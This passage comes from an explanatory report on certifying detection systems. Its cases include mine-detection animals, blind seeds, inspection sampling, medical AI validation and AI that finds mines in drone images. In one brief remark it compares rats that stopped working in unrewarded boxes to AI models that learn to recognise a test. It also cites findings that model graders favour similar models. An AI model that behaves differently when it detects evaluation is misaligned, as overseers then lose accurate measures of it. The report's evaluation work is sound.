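McLean and colleagues made the task hard because they needed missed mines to study, so the 78% and 60% do not measure how reliably dogs work in real minefields. The drop between them is more informative, because the mines stayed in the same places. It suggests that a dog accredited after a drought should take another test after a wet spring. McLean and colleagues recommend regular training at the place of work for the same reason.

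### Local accreditation and rewards

Lebanon has its own version of the IMAS 09.40 series, which covers mine-detection animals. LMAC's *Guide for the use of Mine Detection Dogs (MDD)* (2023) requires a trained dog arriving in Lebanon to spend at least a month with its handler getting used to local weather, vegetation and hazards before its accreditation test. The targets must be real examples of the explosives the dog will search for, and they should have been in the ground for at least three months.

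The training boxes usually measure 10 by 10 metres. Trainers put a small piece of metal under each target so that they can find the target again, and bury more metal where there is no target. The extra metal reveals whether a dog has learned to look for metal.

A typical accreditation test covers about 400 square metres and contains five to seven mines. To pass, the animal must find every mine and give no more than two false alarms. The test is good at rejecting very poor animals but not at separating good ones from mediocre ones. With six mines, a dog with a probability of detection (POD) of 50% has less than a 2% chance of finding them all. The chance is 26% for a dog with a POD of 80% and 53% for one with a POD of 90%.

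LMAC adds other safeguards. The handler gives the dog a detection test every day. A second dog searches the same ground in a different pattern, and the second dog's handler must then be willing to walk on that ground.

Animals also need rewards, which are hard to give in a minefield because the handler doesn't know where the mines are. Rewarding every indication could teach the animal to give false ones. *Evaluating Landmine-detection Rats in Operational Conditions* (Mahoney, Edwards and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier experiment at APOPO in which five rats found an average of 97.8% of mines while they received food for each find. When the food stopped, their accuracy fell within three days. It took an average of four days to recover after the rewards resumed.

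For this reason, APOPO keeps a training site near the minefield, where rats search for mines at known positions and receive food for finding them. Mahoney and colleagues tested whether rewards in one place keep rats accurate in another where they receive none. Each day, the rats searched one box without rewards, then another with rewards. When the boxes looked alike, four of five rats stayed accurate in both, and the fifth began to fail only after 48 days.

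The researchers then hoed the unrewarded box to make it look like ground that a machine had prepared. After 18 to 26 days, three of the four remaining rats began missing mines there but kept finding them in the rewarded box. The same rats had found nearly all the mines in hoed boxes when fed there, so hoeing had not made the mines harder to smell. The rats had apparently learned which kind of ground brought rewards, much as some AI models learn to recognise a test.

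The experiment was small, but it shows that a nearby training site can fail if it looks different from the minefield. Mahoney and colleagues suggest placing bags of TNT on the minefield for several hours, then removing them, so that handlers could reward the rats for finding the scented spots during real work.

### Check strips and hidden seeds

Equipment can fail from one day to the next for mundane reasons. During the trial in Laos, the crew of one digital system connected its receivers in the wrong order, right to left. In the preliminary results, the system detected only 15 of 66 shallower targets. After the analysts corrected the error, the total rose to 58.

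American crews who clear old firing ranges use an instrument verification strip to catch such mistakes. They bury a few metal objects at known positions, cross the strip at the start and end of each day, and compare the strength and position of each signal with the expected values. If the receivers were reversed, the objects would appear in the wrong places on the first morning.

The strip tests the equipment, but it isn't a blind test of the crew, so a separate quality team also hides inert objects, called blind seeds, across the ground the crew will search. Many are standard pieces of steel pipe that give a signal similar to a munition's. The US Department of Defense introduced this combination of strips and seeds in 2009 as Geophysical System Verification.

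Its planning guidance for munitions projects requires crews to detect every quality-control seed. If a crew misses one, there must be an investigation into the cause and then corrective action, which can include searching the affected ground again. The quality team usually buries seeds at depths where a working system should easily detect them, so a miss suggests a fault in the equipment or procedure.

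If a crew recovers 30 out of 30 seeds, the result supports a probability of detection of at least about 90% with 95% confidence, since 0.905³⁰ is about 5%. Supporting 95% at the same confidence would take 59 out of 59. The result applies only to objects like the seeds, not to a small submunition near the limit of the detector's range.

The timing of the seeds also matters. Suppose the crew meets one seed at a random time each day. A fault that lasts all day will probably cause a miss, but if a fault lasts one hour of an eight-hour day, the crew has only a one in eight chance of meeting the seed during that hour. Using more seeds would reveal short faults more often.

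Gaal objected that secret tests in minefields could make deminers careless with real mines. That danger is smaller when one crew maps the signals and another digs, because the mapping crew does not handle the objects and the diggers can treat every signal as a live munition.

### Local validation of medical AI

Hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and record-keeping, so an AI system that works in one may fail in another. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on records from the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63.

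At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the program missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. The sample was large enough that chance cannot explain such a high miss rate. The fall in AUC is harder to interpret, because the researchers and the developer may have defined sepsis differently.

Zech and colleagues found a similar drop in 2018 with a program that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the two hospital systems that had supplied its training data, but 0.82 at a third. Pneumonia was much more common in one of the training systems than in the other, and a similar program could identify almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from. Software can therefore use an X-ray's origin to help guess the diagnosis, but this doesn't work at other hospitals.

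A hospital can test software on its own past cases before using it. It should include enough patients with the disease to calculate a useful upper bound on the miss rate, and separately check the results for any scanner or patient group where the software might perform worse. Past cases may still differ from current ones if the hospital has since changed its equipment or how staff enter data.

### Silent running

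In silent running, the software analyzes current cases alongside the existing process, but staff do not see its output. This tests the software with the actual scanners, network connections and patients without letting an unproven system affect anyone's care.

Repeating the test where the system will be used is slow when the disease is rare. If six in 1,000 women at a breast-screening clinic have cancer, the clinic must screen about 10,000 women to include 60 with cancer. If the software marks 54 of those 60 cancers, its miss ratio is 10%, and the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 19%.

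That estimate includes only cancers that somebody has found. Suppose 12 more are found over the following two years, and the software had marked only three of them. It has then marked 57 of 72, so its miss ratio is 21%, more than twice the first estimate. The clinic should therefore follow up patients before it calculates the final figure, especially since radiologists and software may miss the same faint tumours.

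Silent running also doesn't test how people respond to the software. A radiologist might ignore a correct mark or search less carefully when the software marks nothing. The clinic needs another trial, in which staff use the output, to measure the miss rate of staff and software together. The clinic also needs a rule for what to do if the software, while running silently, finds a dangerous tumour that the radiologist missed. An independent reviewer could check such cases soon afterwards without showing the output to the staff who read the X-rays.

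### Planting test cases in live work

Airports have long used a version of blind seeding called threat image projection. Software occasionally inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to report it like any other threat. Afterwards, the software shows the screener that the image was artificial and whether they caught it.

This gives the airport a hit ratio for real working conditions, where genuine bombs are too rare to provide one. It also gives screeners regular practice and feedback, much as the scented spots would for APOPO's rats. However, screeners may learn to recognise images they have seen before, or notice flaws in how the software inserts them. Their hit ratio on the artificial images would then overstate how often they find real threats.

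A planted case tests only the steps after the point where it is inserted. An image inserted into an X-ray cannot reveal that the X-ray machine is faulty. Likewise, adding an artificial pedestrian to a driverless car's video tests the perception software, but not whether dirt on the lens would hide a real person. To test the camera too, engineers could place a dummy beside the road. To test every step of a request filter, a tester can type a dangerous request into the same window that customers use.

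AI developers can also copy the check strip by running the same 50 known cases every morning. A changed result may reveal an unannounced software update or a camera that has moved. But repeating the cases doesn't add new targets.

### Combining general evidence with a small local test

A local test is usually too small to establish a low miss rate by itself, so certifiers want to combine it with earlier results. Suppose a request filter blocked 299 of 299 dangerous requests in a general trial. A company then wants to use it in another country and tests it on 30 dangerous requests in the local language, again without a miss. One way to combine the trials is to count each general request as a fraction w of a local one:

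effective number of targets = 30 + w × 299

| Weight given to the general trial (w) | Effective number of targets | Upper bound on the local miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 180 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 329 | 0.9% |

Full weight assumes that the filter has the same miss rate in both places. A smaller weight allows for some difference, but the right weight can't be calculated from these two trials alone. The best evidence for choosing it would be results from many earlier sites. If the filter had almost the same miss rate in ten other languages, a high weight might be reasonable for an eleventh that resembles them. The certificate should state the weight and also give the bound from the local test alone.

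The 30 local requests are a good check for a large failure, but not for a moderate one. If the miss rate has risen from 1% to 20%, the chance of at least one miss in 30 is 99.9%. That chance is 79% if the rate has risen to 5%, and 45% if it has risen to 2%. Even if the rate is still 1%, the chance is 26%, so a single miss should lead to an investigation and more local tests before anyone rejects the filter.

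The Vallon results from Laos show the danger of giving earlier evidence too much weight. The team missed one of 21 shallower targets (5%) in Area 1 and eight of 26 (31%) in Area 2. A certifier who gave the Area 1 result full weight when assessing Area 2 would have pooled the two results and estimated a miss rate of 19%.

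## Checking the result with a second search

A detector or dog that does well in a local trial will still miss some mines at that site. Deminers can send a second searcher over all the ground to look for them, or inspectors can search part of it again to check the work. Both approaches depend on how likely the second search is to find mines that the first one missed.

### Two dogs and a shared blind spot

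GICHD lists dogs as a clearance method only in pairs. If each dog finds 95% of the mines and the dogs' misses are independent, the pair misses 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the mines and finds 99.75%.

Now suppose that neither dog can smell 2% of the mines, and that each dog misses another 3% by chance. Each dog still finds 95%, but the pair misses 2.1%, more than eight times as many as before. Adding more dogs cannot bring the figure below 2%.

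Gasser and Thomas note that the statistics are the same whether a fixed fraction of the mines is undetectable or the detector has the same small chance of missing each one. That is true of a single search, but not of repeated ones:

| Why each dog misses 5% of the mines | Missed by two dogs | Missed by three dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 2% undetectable, 3% chance | 2.1% | 2.0% |
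| All 5% undetectable | 5% | 5% |

To find out which row is true, testers have to send both dogs over the same mines, rather than testing each dog on different ones, and count the mines that both miss. With 300 mines, they should expect fewer than one joint miss if the dogs' misses are independent, and about six if 2% of the mines are undetectable.

Certifying directly that the pair misses at most 0.25% of targets would take 1,197 targets with none missed by both dogs, whereas 59 targets without a miss are enough to certify that each dog misses at most 5%. Multiplying the two dogs' separately certified miss rates also gives 0.25%, but this assumes that their misses are independent, and that assumption replaces testing on more than 1,100 additional targets.

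Misses can be correlated even if every mine is detectable. Suppose dogs miss 10% of mines in dry ground and 40% in wet ground, and half the mines lie in each. A single dog misses 25% on average. Two dogs miss 1% in the dry ground and 16% in the wet, an average of 8.5%, although multiplying 25% by 25% gives only 6.25%. The general formula is

P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂ + cov(m₁, m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average miss rates of the two searches. The covariance, cov, is positive if the mines that are hard for one searcher also tend to be hard for the other. Eckhardt and Lee published a version of this result for software in 1985. Four years later, Littlewood and Miller showed that the covariance can be negative when the two methods differ, which makes the pair better than independent.

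Suppose half the mines contain little metal but leak explosive, while the other half contain plenty of metal in a sealed case. A metal detector misses 19% of the low-metal mines and 1% of the sealed ones, while a dog misses 1% of the low-metal mines and 19% of the sealed ones. Each misses 10% overall. Searching with both would miss 0.19% of the mines, whereas searching twice with the metal detector would miss 1.8%. This supports the proposal in *Quality and equipment considerations in humanitarian demining* to search the same ground with different tools.

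According to GICHD's guide to clearing improvised explosive devices, inspectors in mine action normally check land with the same procedures and equipment that the deminers used, because this is fair and reliable. It is fair to the deminers, who could not have found anything their equipment was unable to detect. But an inspector with the same metal detector will probably miss the same low-metal mines.

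### Estimating the number missed from the overlap

Searching the same ground twice can also help estimate how many mines remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many of those appear in a second catch.

Suppose one dog finds 45 mines and another finds 40, including 36 that the first dog also found. The second dog therefore found 36 of the first dog's 45 mines, or 80%. If it found 80% of all the mines, the field held 40 / 0.8 = 50. Together the dogs found 45 + 40 − 36 = 49 different mines, so about one remains. A shorter formula gives the same answer:

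missed by both ≈ (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both

Here that is 9 × 4 / 36 = 1. The standard error is also about one, so two or three remaining mines would not be surprising.

The estimate is too low if the dogs tend to miss the same mines. Suppose a field holds 80 easy mines, which each dog finds 95% of the time, and 20 difficult ones, which each dog finds 30% of the time. On average, both dogs find 74 of the mines, and each finds 8 more that the other misses. The formula gives 8 × 8 / 74, or about one missed mine, but the true number is ten. Almost all the mines that both dogs find are easy ones, so the overlap mainly measures how well the dogs find easy mines.

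If no dog can smell a certain kind of mine, the overlap between two dog searches can't show how many of that kind remain. A field with 50 detectable mines would produce the same results whether it also held ten undetectable ones or none. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum unless the two methods have different weaknesses.

The handlers must also work without knowing each other's results, and the mines must stay in the ground until both dogs have finished. If deminers remove the first dog's 45 mines before the second dog starts, there is no overlap to count. They can still estimate the total if they assume the dogs are equally good. If the second dog then finds four mines, the field held about 45² / (45 − 4) = 49.4 mines. The dogs found 49, so on average 0.4 of a mine remains. A shared blind spot makes this estimate too low as well.

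A company could use the overlap method on real messages, where nobody knows how many are dangerous. Suppose it runs two request filters side by side for a week, and people check everything that either filter flags. One filter finds 80 dangerous requests and the other finds 70, including 56 that the first also found. That leaves 24 that only the first filter found and 14 that only the second found, so the estimate is that both missed 24 × 14 / 56 = 6 dangerous requests. The company can measure how far such estimates fall short by trying the method on a test set with known answers.

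### Programs and AI models that fail together

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separate teams write programs with independent faults. Engineers had hoped so, because several versions could then vote on each answer. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without working together. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

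The researchers ran every program on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed together. Some of the students had made similar mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

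The students' programs were small, so the factor of ten does not apply to other software. But the experiment showed that keeping developers apart does not guarantee that their programs will fail independently.

AI models have even more in common, because developers train many of them on similar text with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among three wrong answers. The errors of larger and more accurate models were more alike, even when different companies had built the models.

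*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. When models graded other models' answers, they gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. An evaluator who uses one model to grade another may therefore miss mistakes that both models make.

These results do not directly measure how often two filters miss the same dangerous request. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. A certifier needs to measure joint misses for the particular pair of systems.

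Even a modest correlation greatly reduces the benefit of a second filter. If two filters each have a miss rate p and their misses have a correlation ρ, the share of dangerous requests that gets past both is p² + ρ × p × (1 − p). With p at 5%, that share is 0.25% if the misses are independent, 0.7% at a correlation of 0.1, and 1.7% at 0.3.

A company may benefit more from two different kinds of check than from two similar filters. One could screen the user's request and the other the model's answer, since a disguised request may still produce an answer that is plainly about making a weapon.

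### Inspecting cleared land under IMAS 09.20

Searching all the land twice is expensive, so some authorities inspect only a sample of it. The guidelines for doing this, IMAS 09.20, came from a working group that began in late 1999 and looked at quality control in other industries. The group borrowed a method called acceptance sampling from ISO 2859, a standard for checking batches of factory products such as car parts. GICHD describes how it works for land:

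1. The authority divides the cleared land into lots.
2. It looks up the sample size in a table. The sample is larger for land that people will use heavily, such as a school or footpath, and smaller for an operator with a good record.
3. Inspectors choose square metres at random, singly or in clusters of up to 30, and search them again.
4. The authority rejects the lot if the sample contains too many non-conforming square metres, such as ones with a missed mine.

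For a lot of 8,000 square metres, the sample ranges from 334 square metres for little-used land cleared by a trusted operator to 1,173 for heavily used land cleared by a new one.

The method's quality limit is 0.35% non-conforming square metres. If each holds one mine, that is 35 mines per hectare, more than most Afghan minefields in Trevelyan's records held before clearance. A lot of 8,000 square metres at the limit would have 28 non-conforming square metres. A sample of 444 square metres, the size for moderately used land and a trusted operator, has about an 80% chance of including at least one. If the lot contains a single missed mine, the sample has only a 5.6% chance of including it.

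Inspectors need to sample a larger share of a smaller lot. In GICHD's example, they re-search 339 square metres of a 1,350-square-metre lot. If one missed mine remains in the lot, they have a 339 / 1,350 = 25% chance of including it in the sample.

A clean sample therefore does little to change an authority's estimate of the risk. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that the lot contains one missed mine, and a 99% probability that it contains none. After the inspectors find nothing, the probability of a missed mine is

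0.01 × 0.75 / (0.01 × 0.75 + 0.99) = 0.75%

When the inspectors search a quarter of the land again, the risk falls from 1% to 0.75% only if they find every mine in that quarter. If they use the same method as the deminers and miss the same kinds of mines, the risk falls by less.

Inspection is more worthwhile where the authority has reason to expect misses. At GICHD's estimated price of 82 cents per square metre, inspecting one such lot costs about $280. If each lot had a 1% chance of containing a missed mine, inspectors would have to visit about 400 lots and spend $111,000 to find a mine. If a careless team had left a mine in one of every five lots, inspectors would find one for about $5,500.

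*Hazards and quality control in humanitarian demining* (2018) likewise concludes that the sampling plans are not always the best choice when cost and other concerns are considered. ISO 2859 also assumes that every item in a batch comes from the same process under the same conditions. That may be true of car parts, but conditions vary within a field that has a wet corner and a hard-packed track.

IMAS 09.20 is probably no longer in force. GICHD called for a complete revision of it in 2012. UNMAS's 2016 quality management standard refers readers to IMAS 07.40 for inspecting products and does not list 09.20 among its references. The 2019 amendment of UNMAS's land release standard adds that formal inspections after clearance "may not always be necessary or justified". Neither UNMAS standard says that 09.20 has been withdrawn, so a certifier should ask the national authority which rules apply.

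### What inspectors found in 7.1 million square metres

GICHD's 2012 review examined six countries that inspect finished land, none of which followed IMAS 09.20 exactly. The review identifies the countries only by letter because its researchers agreed not to link results to named countries. The table leaves out Country D, which had no figure for the area inspected in 2010.

| Country | Share of land inspected | Area inspected in 2010 (m²) | Found by inspectors | Found later on released land |
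|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | At most 5% | 635,000 | 8 mines since 2004 | 58 items, 1998–2010 |
| B | About 1% | 500,000 | 2 items in 2010, 5 in 2009 | 83 items, according to unofficial reports |
| C | 10–30% | 2,637,729 | No mines since 2003, but other munitions on about 14 occasions in ten years | None |
| E | 23% | 3,259,400 | None since 2006 | Not given |
| F | Mostly near known mines | 14,000 | 3 mines since 2006 | Not given |

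GICHD estimates that inspections of cleared land in 2010 covered 7.1 million square metres, cost $5.9 million and found about six mines, or roughly a million dollars per mine. It concludes that inspection adds very little confidence because clearance is already of high quality.

The count of six is too high because it includes two items from Country D, which were not mines, and the total area excludes that country. Without them, the count is 3.7. It is a fraction because GICHD used yearly averages for Countries A and F. It is also unclear whether Country B's two items were explosives or large pieces of metal.

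The cost estimate is probably too low, because GICHD priced all the land at 82 cents per square metre, while its own estimates for Countries A, B and F work out at $1.66 to $4.07. Using those estimates where they exist raises the total to about $7 million, or nearly $2 million per mine. These corrections strengthen the case against routine inspection.

The conclusion about quality is less secure, because inspectors find few mines if deminers miss few, but also if the land held few to begin with. If the 7 million square metres originally held one mine per hectare, or about 700 mines, leaving four would mean a miss rate of about 0.5%. If they held one mine per ten hectares, leaving four would mean a miss rate of about 5%. The inspection results suggest that most of this land is fairly safe, but they do not measure how well the deminers searched it.

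The average also doesn't show how results differed between countries. In 2010, Countries C and E accounted for 84% of the inspected area but none of the missed mines. All 3.7 finds came from the other three countries, where only 1.15 million square metres were inspected.

Items found later are the more serious problem for GICHD's conclusion. In Country A, people found 58 missed items on released land over 13 years, or about 4.5 a year, while inspectors found about one a year. In Country B, inspectors found two items in 2010 by searching about 1% of the land. If that 1% was typical, roughly 200 items remained in the rest, although a count of two is consistent with anything from about 25 to 700. The true number may be lower because the inspectors partly chose places where mines were more likely. Even so, the unofficial total of 83 later finds is not surprising.

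These numbers do not give a miss rate either, because the review does not report how many mines the deminers removed from the same land. But they show that inspectors can find almost nothing while dozens of missed items remain. GICHD acknowledges that few official statistics exist on accidents on cleared land.

Some of the missed items lay where nobody had expected any. According to GICHD, surveyors had sometimes drawn the hazard boundary in the wrong place, so deminers never searched that ground. In Country F, inspectors spent 80% of their time in areas where deminers had found mines, but all three mines the inspectors found lay outside the known rows.

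### Inspection as an incentive

All six countries wanted to keep inspecting, mainly because they believed it made operators work more carefully. An operator whose land fails inspection may lose its reputation and have to clear the land again at its own expense. GICHD's *post clearance inspection how much is enough* similarly says that inspection reveals little about the quality of the work but can encourage deminers to do it better. Some authorities thought this incentive was especially important for commercial companies competing on price.

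The evidence for this effect is mostly opinion. About 14 of the world's 50 or so mine action programmes inspected land after clearance, and GICHD reports a general impression that clearance was no worse in the others. Nobody appears to have compared the two groups using records of missed mines.

An incentive also depends on the chance of getting caught. An operator who leaves one mine in a large field has little to fear from an inspector who searches 1% of the field. If the contract requires deminers to remove all metal, inspectors can improve their chances of catching a poor search by looking for scrap as well as mines. The Cambodian site described earlier held about one metal fragment per square metre. If a team there skipped 1% of a 1,350-square-metre lot, it would leave about 14 fragments. Inspectors who searched a random quarter of the lot would have a 98% chance of finding at least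 one, compared with 25% for a single mine.

Countries A and B required only that deminers investigate every signal, not that they remove all the metal. Inspectors can barely check whether deminers did this once rain has smoothed over the holes. Country A did count large uninvestigated pieces of metal as serious failures, and in 2010 its operators had to clear 55,182 square metres again.

Inspection also does more to improve deminers' work if it happens soon after the search. Trevelyan argues that deminers make fewer mistakes with immediate feedback than with an inspection weeks or months later, and favours hiding known targets for them to find as they work. In Afghanistan, DMAC's procedure lets monitors who doubt a team's work sample the ground it has finished while it is still clearing another part of the same site.

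GICHD also recommends concentrating inspections on new operators, teams with poor records and difficult ground. IMAS 09.20 discouraged this because it biases the sample. Targeted inspection finds more mines per day, but only a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how many remain. An authority that wants both can target most of its inspections and choose the rest at random.

The same applies to reviewing messages that a request filter has allowed through. If the filter misses one dangerous request among 10 million messages a day, reviewers who read a random 10,000 have a 0.1% chance of seeing it. They have a much better chance if they read the 10,000 messages that came closest to being blocked, but they will still miss a dangerous request that the filter scored as completely harmless.

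### Cancers diagnosed between screenings

Breast screening has an advantage over demining because many missed tumours eventually cause symptoms. An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear screening and before the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a trial that used these cancers to test AI-supported screening in about 106,000 Swedish women.

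The researchers randomly assigned the women to two groups of about equal size. In one group, two radiologists read each X-ray, much as two dogs search the same ground. In the other, software scored each X-ray for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most X-rays then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two.

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
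| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The group with AI did not have more false alarms than the group without it. Its rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial included more than 100,000 women, but only 175 had interval cancers, too few to tell whether AI lowered the rate.

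Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of misses. Some of these tumours may not have existed or been visible at the screening. Some missed tumours grow too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening, so they aren't counted.

The trial offers some evidence of these slow tumours. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of tumours, yet doctors knew of 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance could explain part of the gap, but some women in the group without AI probably had tumours that nobody had found. If that group also had 420 tumours, its radiologists found only 62% of them rather than 73.8%. Some slow tumours might never cause harm, so finding more of them is not purely a benefit.

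### Using later finds to improve the next test

Like the accident records described earlier, mines found on released land come to light too late to replace a trial, but they can show that the trial was too optimistic. Suppose a certificate gives a miss rate of at most 5%, and deminers remove 200 mines from a district. They should leave at most about ten behind. If farmers later find 20, the deminers missed at least 20 of 220, or 9%, and any mines still in the ground would raise that figure. Probably either the trial conditions differed from the district's or the deminers did not follow the certified procedure.

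UNMAS recommends surveying released land and checking national health records as well as the mine action programme's own data. These searches will still miss mines that nobody has disturbed, so finding nothing is much weaker evidence where few people use the land.

A mine found later can also reveal a gap in the trial. If investigators record its type, depth and soil, testers can include similar targets in the next trial. UNMAS requires programmes to record which teams and equipment worked at each site, so investigators can check whether other land searched by the same team or with the same detector has the same problem. An AI developer similarly needs to record the software version and threshold used for each decision.

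A request filter's misses may never be discovered this way, since a person who got help making a weapon is unlikely to report it. However, a company that stores past requests can search them again with a newer filter, which is far cheaper than searching land again. Suppose the old filter blocked 2,970 dangerous requests in a month, and the new one finds 30 more that the old one let through. The old filter's miss rate that month was then at least 1%. Developers can use the 30 requests to see what to fix, but the repaired filter still needs a full trial on new requests.

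## A worked example with AI that looks for mines in drone images

Software that looks for mines in drone photographs is both a demining tool and an AI system, so its certification can use every step described so far. Survey teams in Ukraine already use such software. In published tests, its hit ratio fell sharply on images unlike those it was trained on, and a certificate has to cover performance on such images.

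### How survey teams use the software

Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), a charity that clears mines in Ukraine, flies drones during non-technical survey. In this first step of land release, a team maps dangerous ground without entering it. Htut's *AI and Non-Technical Survey* describes the process. The drone takes overlapping colour photographs, each tagged with its position. The team uploads them to SpotlightAI, a web service whose detection model draws a box around anything that resembles a mine, a rocket or another explosive item. A person then marks each box as confirmed, suspect or removed, and exports the points to a map. Before December 2023, staff searched the images frame by frame themselves.

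By October 2025, NPA had processed more than a million images this way and confirmed 17,625 points on about 6,600 hectares. Those totals do not include the mines that the software missed. A reviewer who looks only at the boxes will not find those mines either, because this check, like the radar in Yvinec's example, can reject false alarms but not add detections.

NPA also compared two survey teams over six weeks in 2025. The team with the software classified 4.9% of its assigned land as hazardous, and the team without it classified 1.7%. Htut uses this percentage as a stand-in for accuracy. But the teams worked in different villages and found only two hazardous areas each, so the first team's villages may have held more mines. A team could also raise its percentage by drawing the boundaries of hazardous areas too wide. Htut acknowledges that the study was not a double-blind test and does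 not establish cause.

Colour cameras are suited to finding mines on the surface. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026) compares nine kinds of sensor on the Demining Research Community's test field in Oklahoma, which holds 150 explosive items. Colour images showed 94.8% of the surface items, but only 45.4% of targets could be uniquely identified. Ground-penetrating radar found 55.6% of buried plastic items from a cart and 18.2% from a drone. Hand-held metal detectors and magnetometers found fewer than 10% of plastic items.

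### Published hit ratios on new ground

*Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems for Humanitarian Mine Action in Ukraine* (Crowther and Shepel, 2024) describes an official trial that the United Nations Development Programme ran in central Ukraine in May 2024. Seven organisations brought drones, sensors and software. The testers laid 27 real items without explosive in 1.44 hectares of trenches, vegetation and flat ground, and six more in 5.75 hectares that imitated lightly contaminated land. Each team could first adjust its equipment on a separate area with four items.

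The two best teams each found just over 55% of the targets. One of them used only cameras and found 78% of the surface items in the smaller area. The published percentages fit 14 finds out of 18, which supports a POD of only about 56%. No team could reliably find buried plastic mines.

Some of these results may be too good, because the testers could lay the items only the day before, and disturbed earth or dead plants probably showed where some were buried. Scrap on the range also distorted the false alarm rate. The layout was new to the teams, but Crowther and Shepel do not explain how the testers kept the positions secret.

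In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 versions of detection software on images of grass and gravel in Italy, then tested them on images from the United States. The targets were imitations of two mines, the PMA-2 and the PFM-1, a plastic mine about the size of a phone that is scattered from the air. The version with the best overall result on the American images found 67.5% of the labelled targets. The test was not blind, because the researchers had corrected the labels themselves. They also used the same images to choose the best of the 35 versions and to report its result, which makes the result look slightly better than it is.

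The American images contain 3,856 labelled targets, but the images are frames from ten folders of video, so the number of separate mines is much smaller. A mine that the software misses in one frame may appear again in the next. The 67.5% is therefore the share of labelled targets that the software detected, and the share of mines it found could be higher or lower.

Lekhak and colleagues also found serious errors in the dataset's original labels. The American labels had the codes for the two mine types swapped, and correcting this raised the average score of one family of models by about 25 percentage points. In the Italian test images, correction raised the number of labelled targets from 892 to 1,056. Under the original labels, finding an unlabelled mine counted as a false alarm, while missing it did not count as an error.

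The largest drop comes from a study of the PFM-1 at Binghamton University, Karwandyar and colleagues' *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines* (2026). Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing*, gives the figures for two models:

| Training images | Mines found in the original test | Mines found in separately collected images |
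|---|---|---|
| PFM-1 only | 93% | 24% |
| PFM-1 and everyday objects | 85% | 14% |

On the new images, 74–80% of the models' reports were correct. The main failure was therefore missed mines rather than false alarms, and a certifier who checked only whether the reports were correct would not have noticed it. Although the images were new to the models, the researchers placed the mines themselves, and Rock-Torcivia does not describe the test as blind.

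The models also did better on 3D-printed replicas than on real inert mines, scoring 75–80% on several measures compared with 60–70%. The researchers suspect that the gap comes from the paint, or from a letter cut into the inert mines to mark them as training devices. A trial that used only replicas could overstate the hit ratio.

### Where the guidance places drones and AI

Current guidance mainly treats drone images as an aid to survey and planning. GICHD's *Unmanned systems* lists mapping during non-technical survey as a use of drones, and describes drone-mounted metal detectors and radar as still under study. *UAS application in NTS*, from a Serbian Mine Action Centre training course in February 2026, links drone images to IMAS 08.10, on non-technical survey, and to IMAS 09.10, where they help plan clearance. *State standardization now recognizes the use of UAV and satellite imagery*,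 from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that Ukraine has adopted a state standard, 8820-5:2024, that regulates the analysis of drone and satellite images in surveys.

GICHD's *Innovation Conference Report 2025* describes a review of IMAS 07.11, the international land release standard, to cover new survey technologies. At the same conference, the humanitarian AI expert Michael Tjalve argued that AI in mine action needs sustained human oversight. A certifier should check which edition of the standard the national authority applies. The certifier should also agree a tolerable miss rate with the authority, because requiring a human reviewer does not limit how many mines the reviewer never sees.

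### The claim and its permitted use

The system, trial and results from here on are invented. The system consists of version 4.2 of a detection model at a fixed threshold, a specified camera flown on a drone at 10 metres, and one trained reviewer. Its developer wants a certificate stating, with 95% confidence, that the system finds at least 99% of surface-laid mines in each of four terrains: ploughed soil, gravel, crop stubble and short grass.

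The certificate would let a survey team use the system to find surface-laid mines and to help decide where dangerous ground begins. It would not let anyone release land on the grounds that the system found no mines. Gasser (2024), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?*, asks who would walk on land declared safe by an unproven technology after only one or two trials. Even if a system finds every surface mine, that does not show that the land is free of buried ones.

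The two uses are easy to confuse. Htut explains that when an NPA team finds no evidence of explosives at a site, it recommends removing the site from the national database. If drone images were the only evidence, a missed mine could lead to that recommendation. The certificate therefore requires independent evidence, such as interviews and military records, before a team recommends removing a site.

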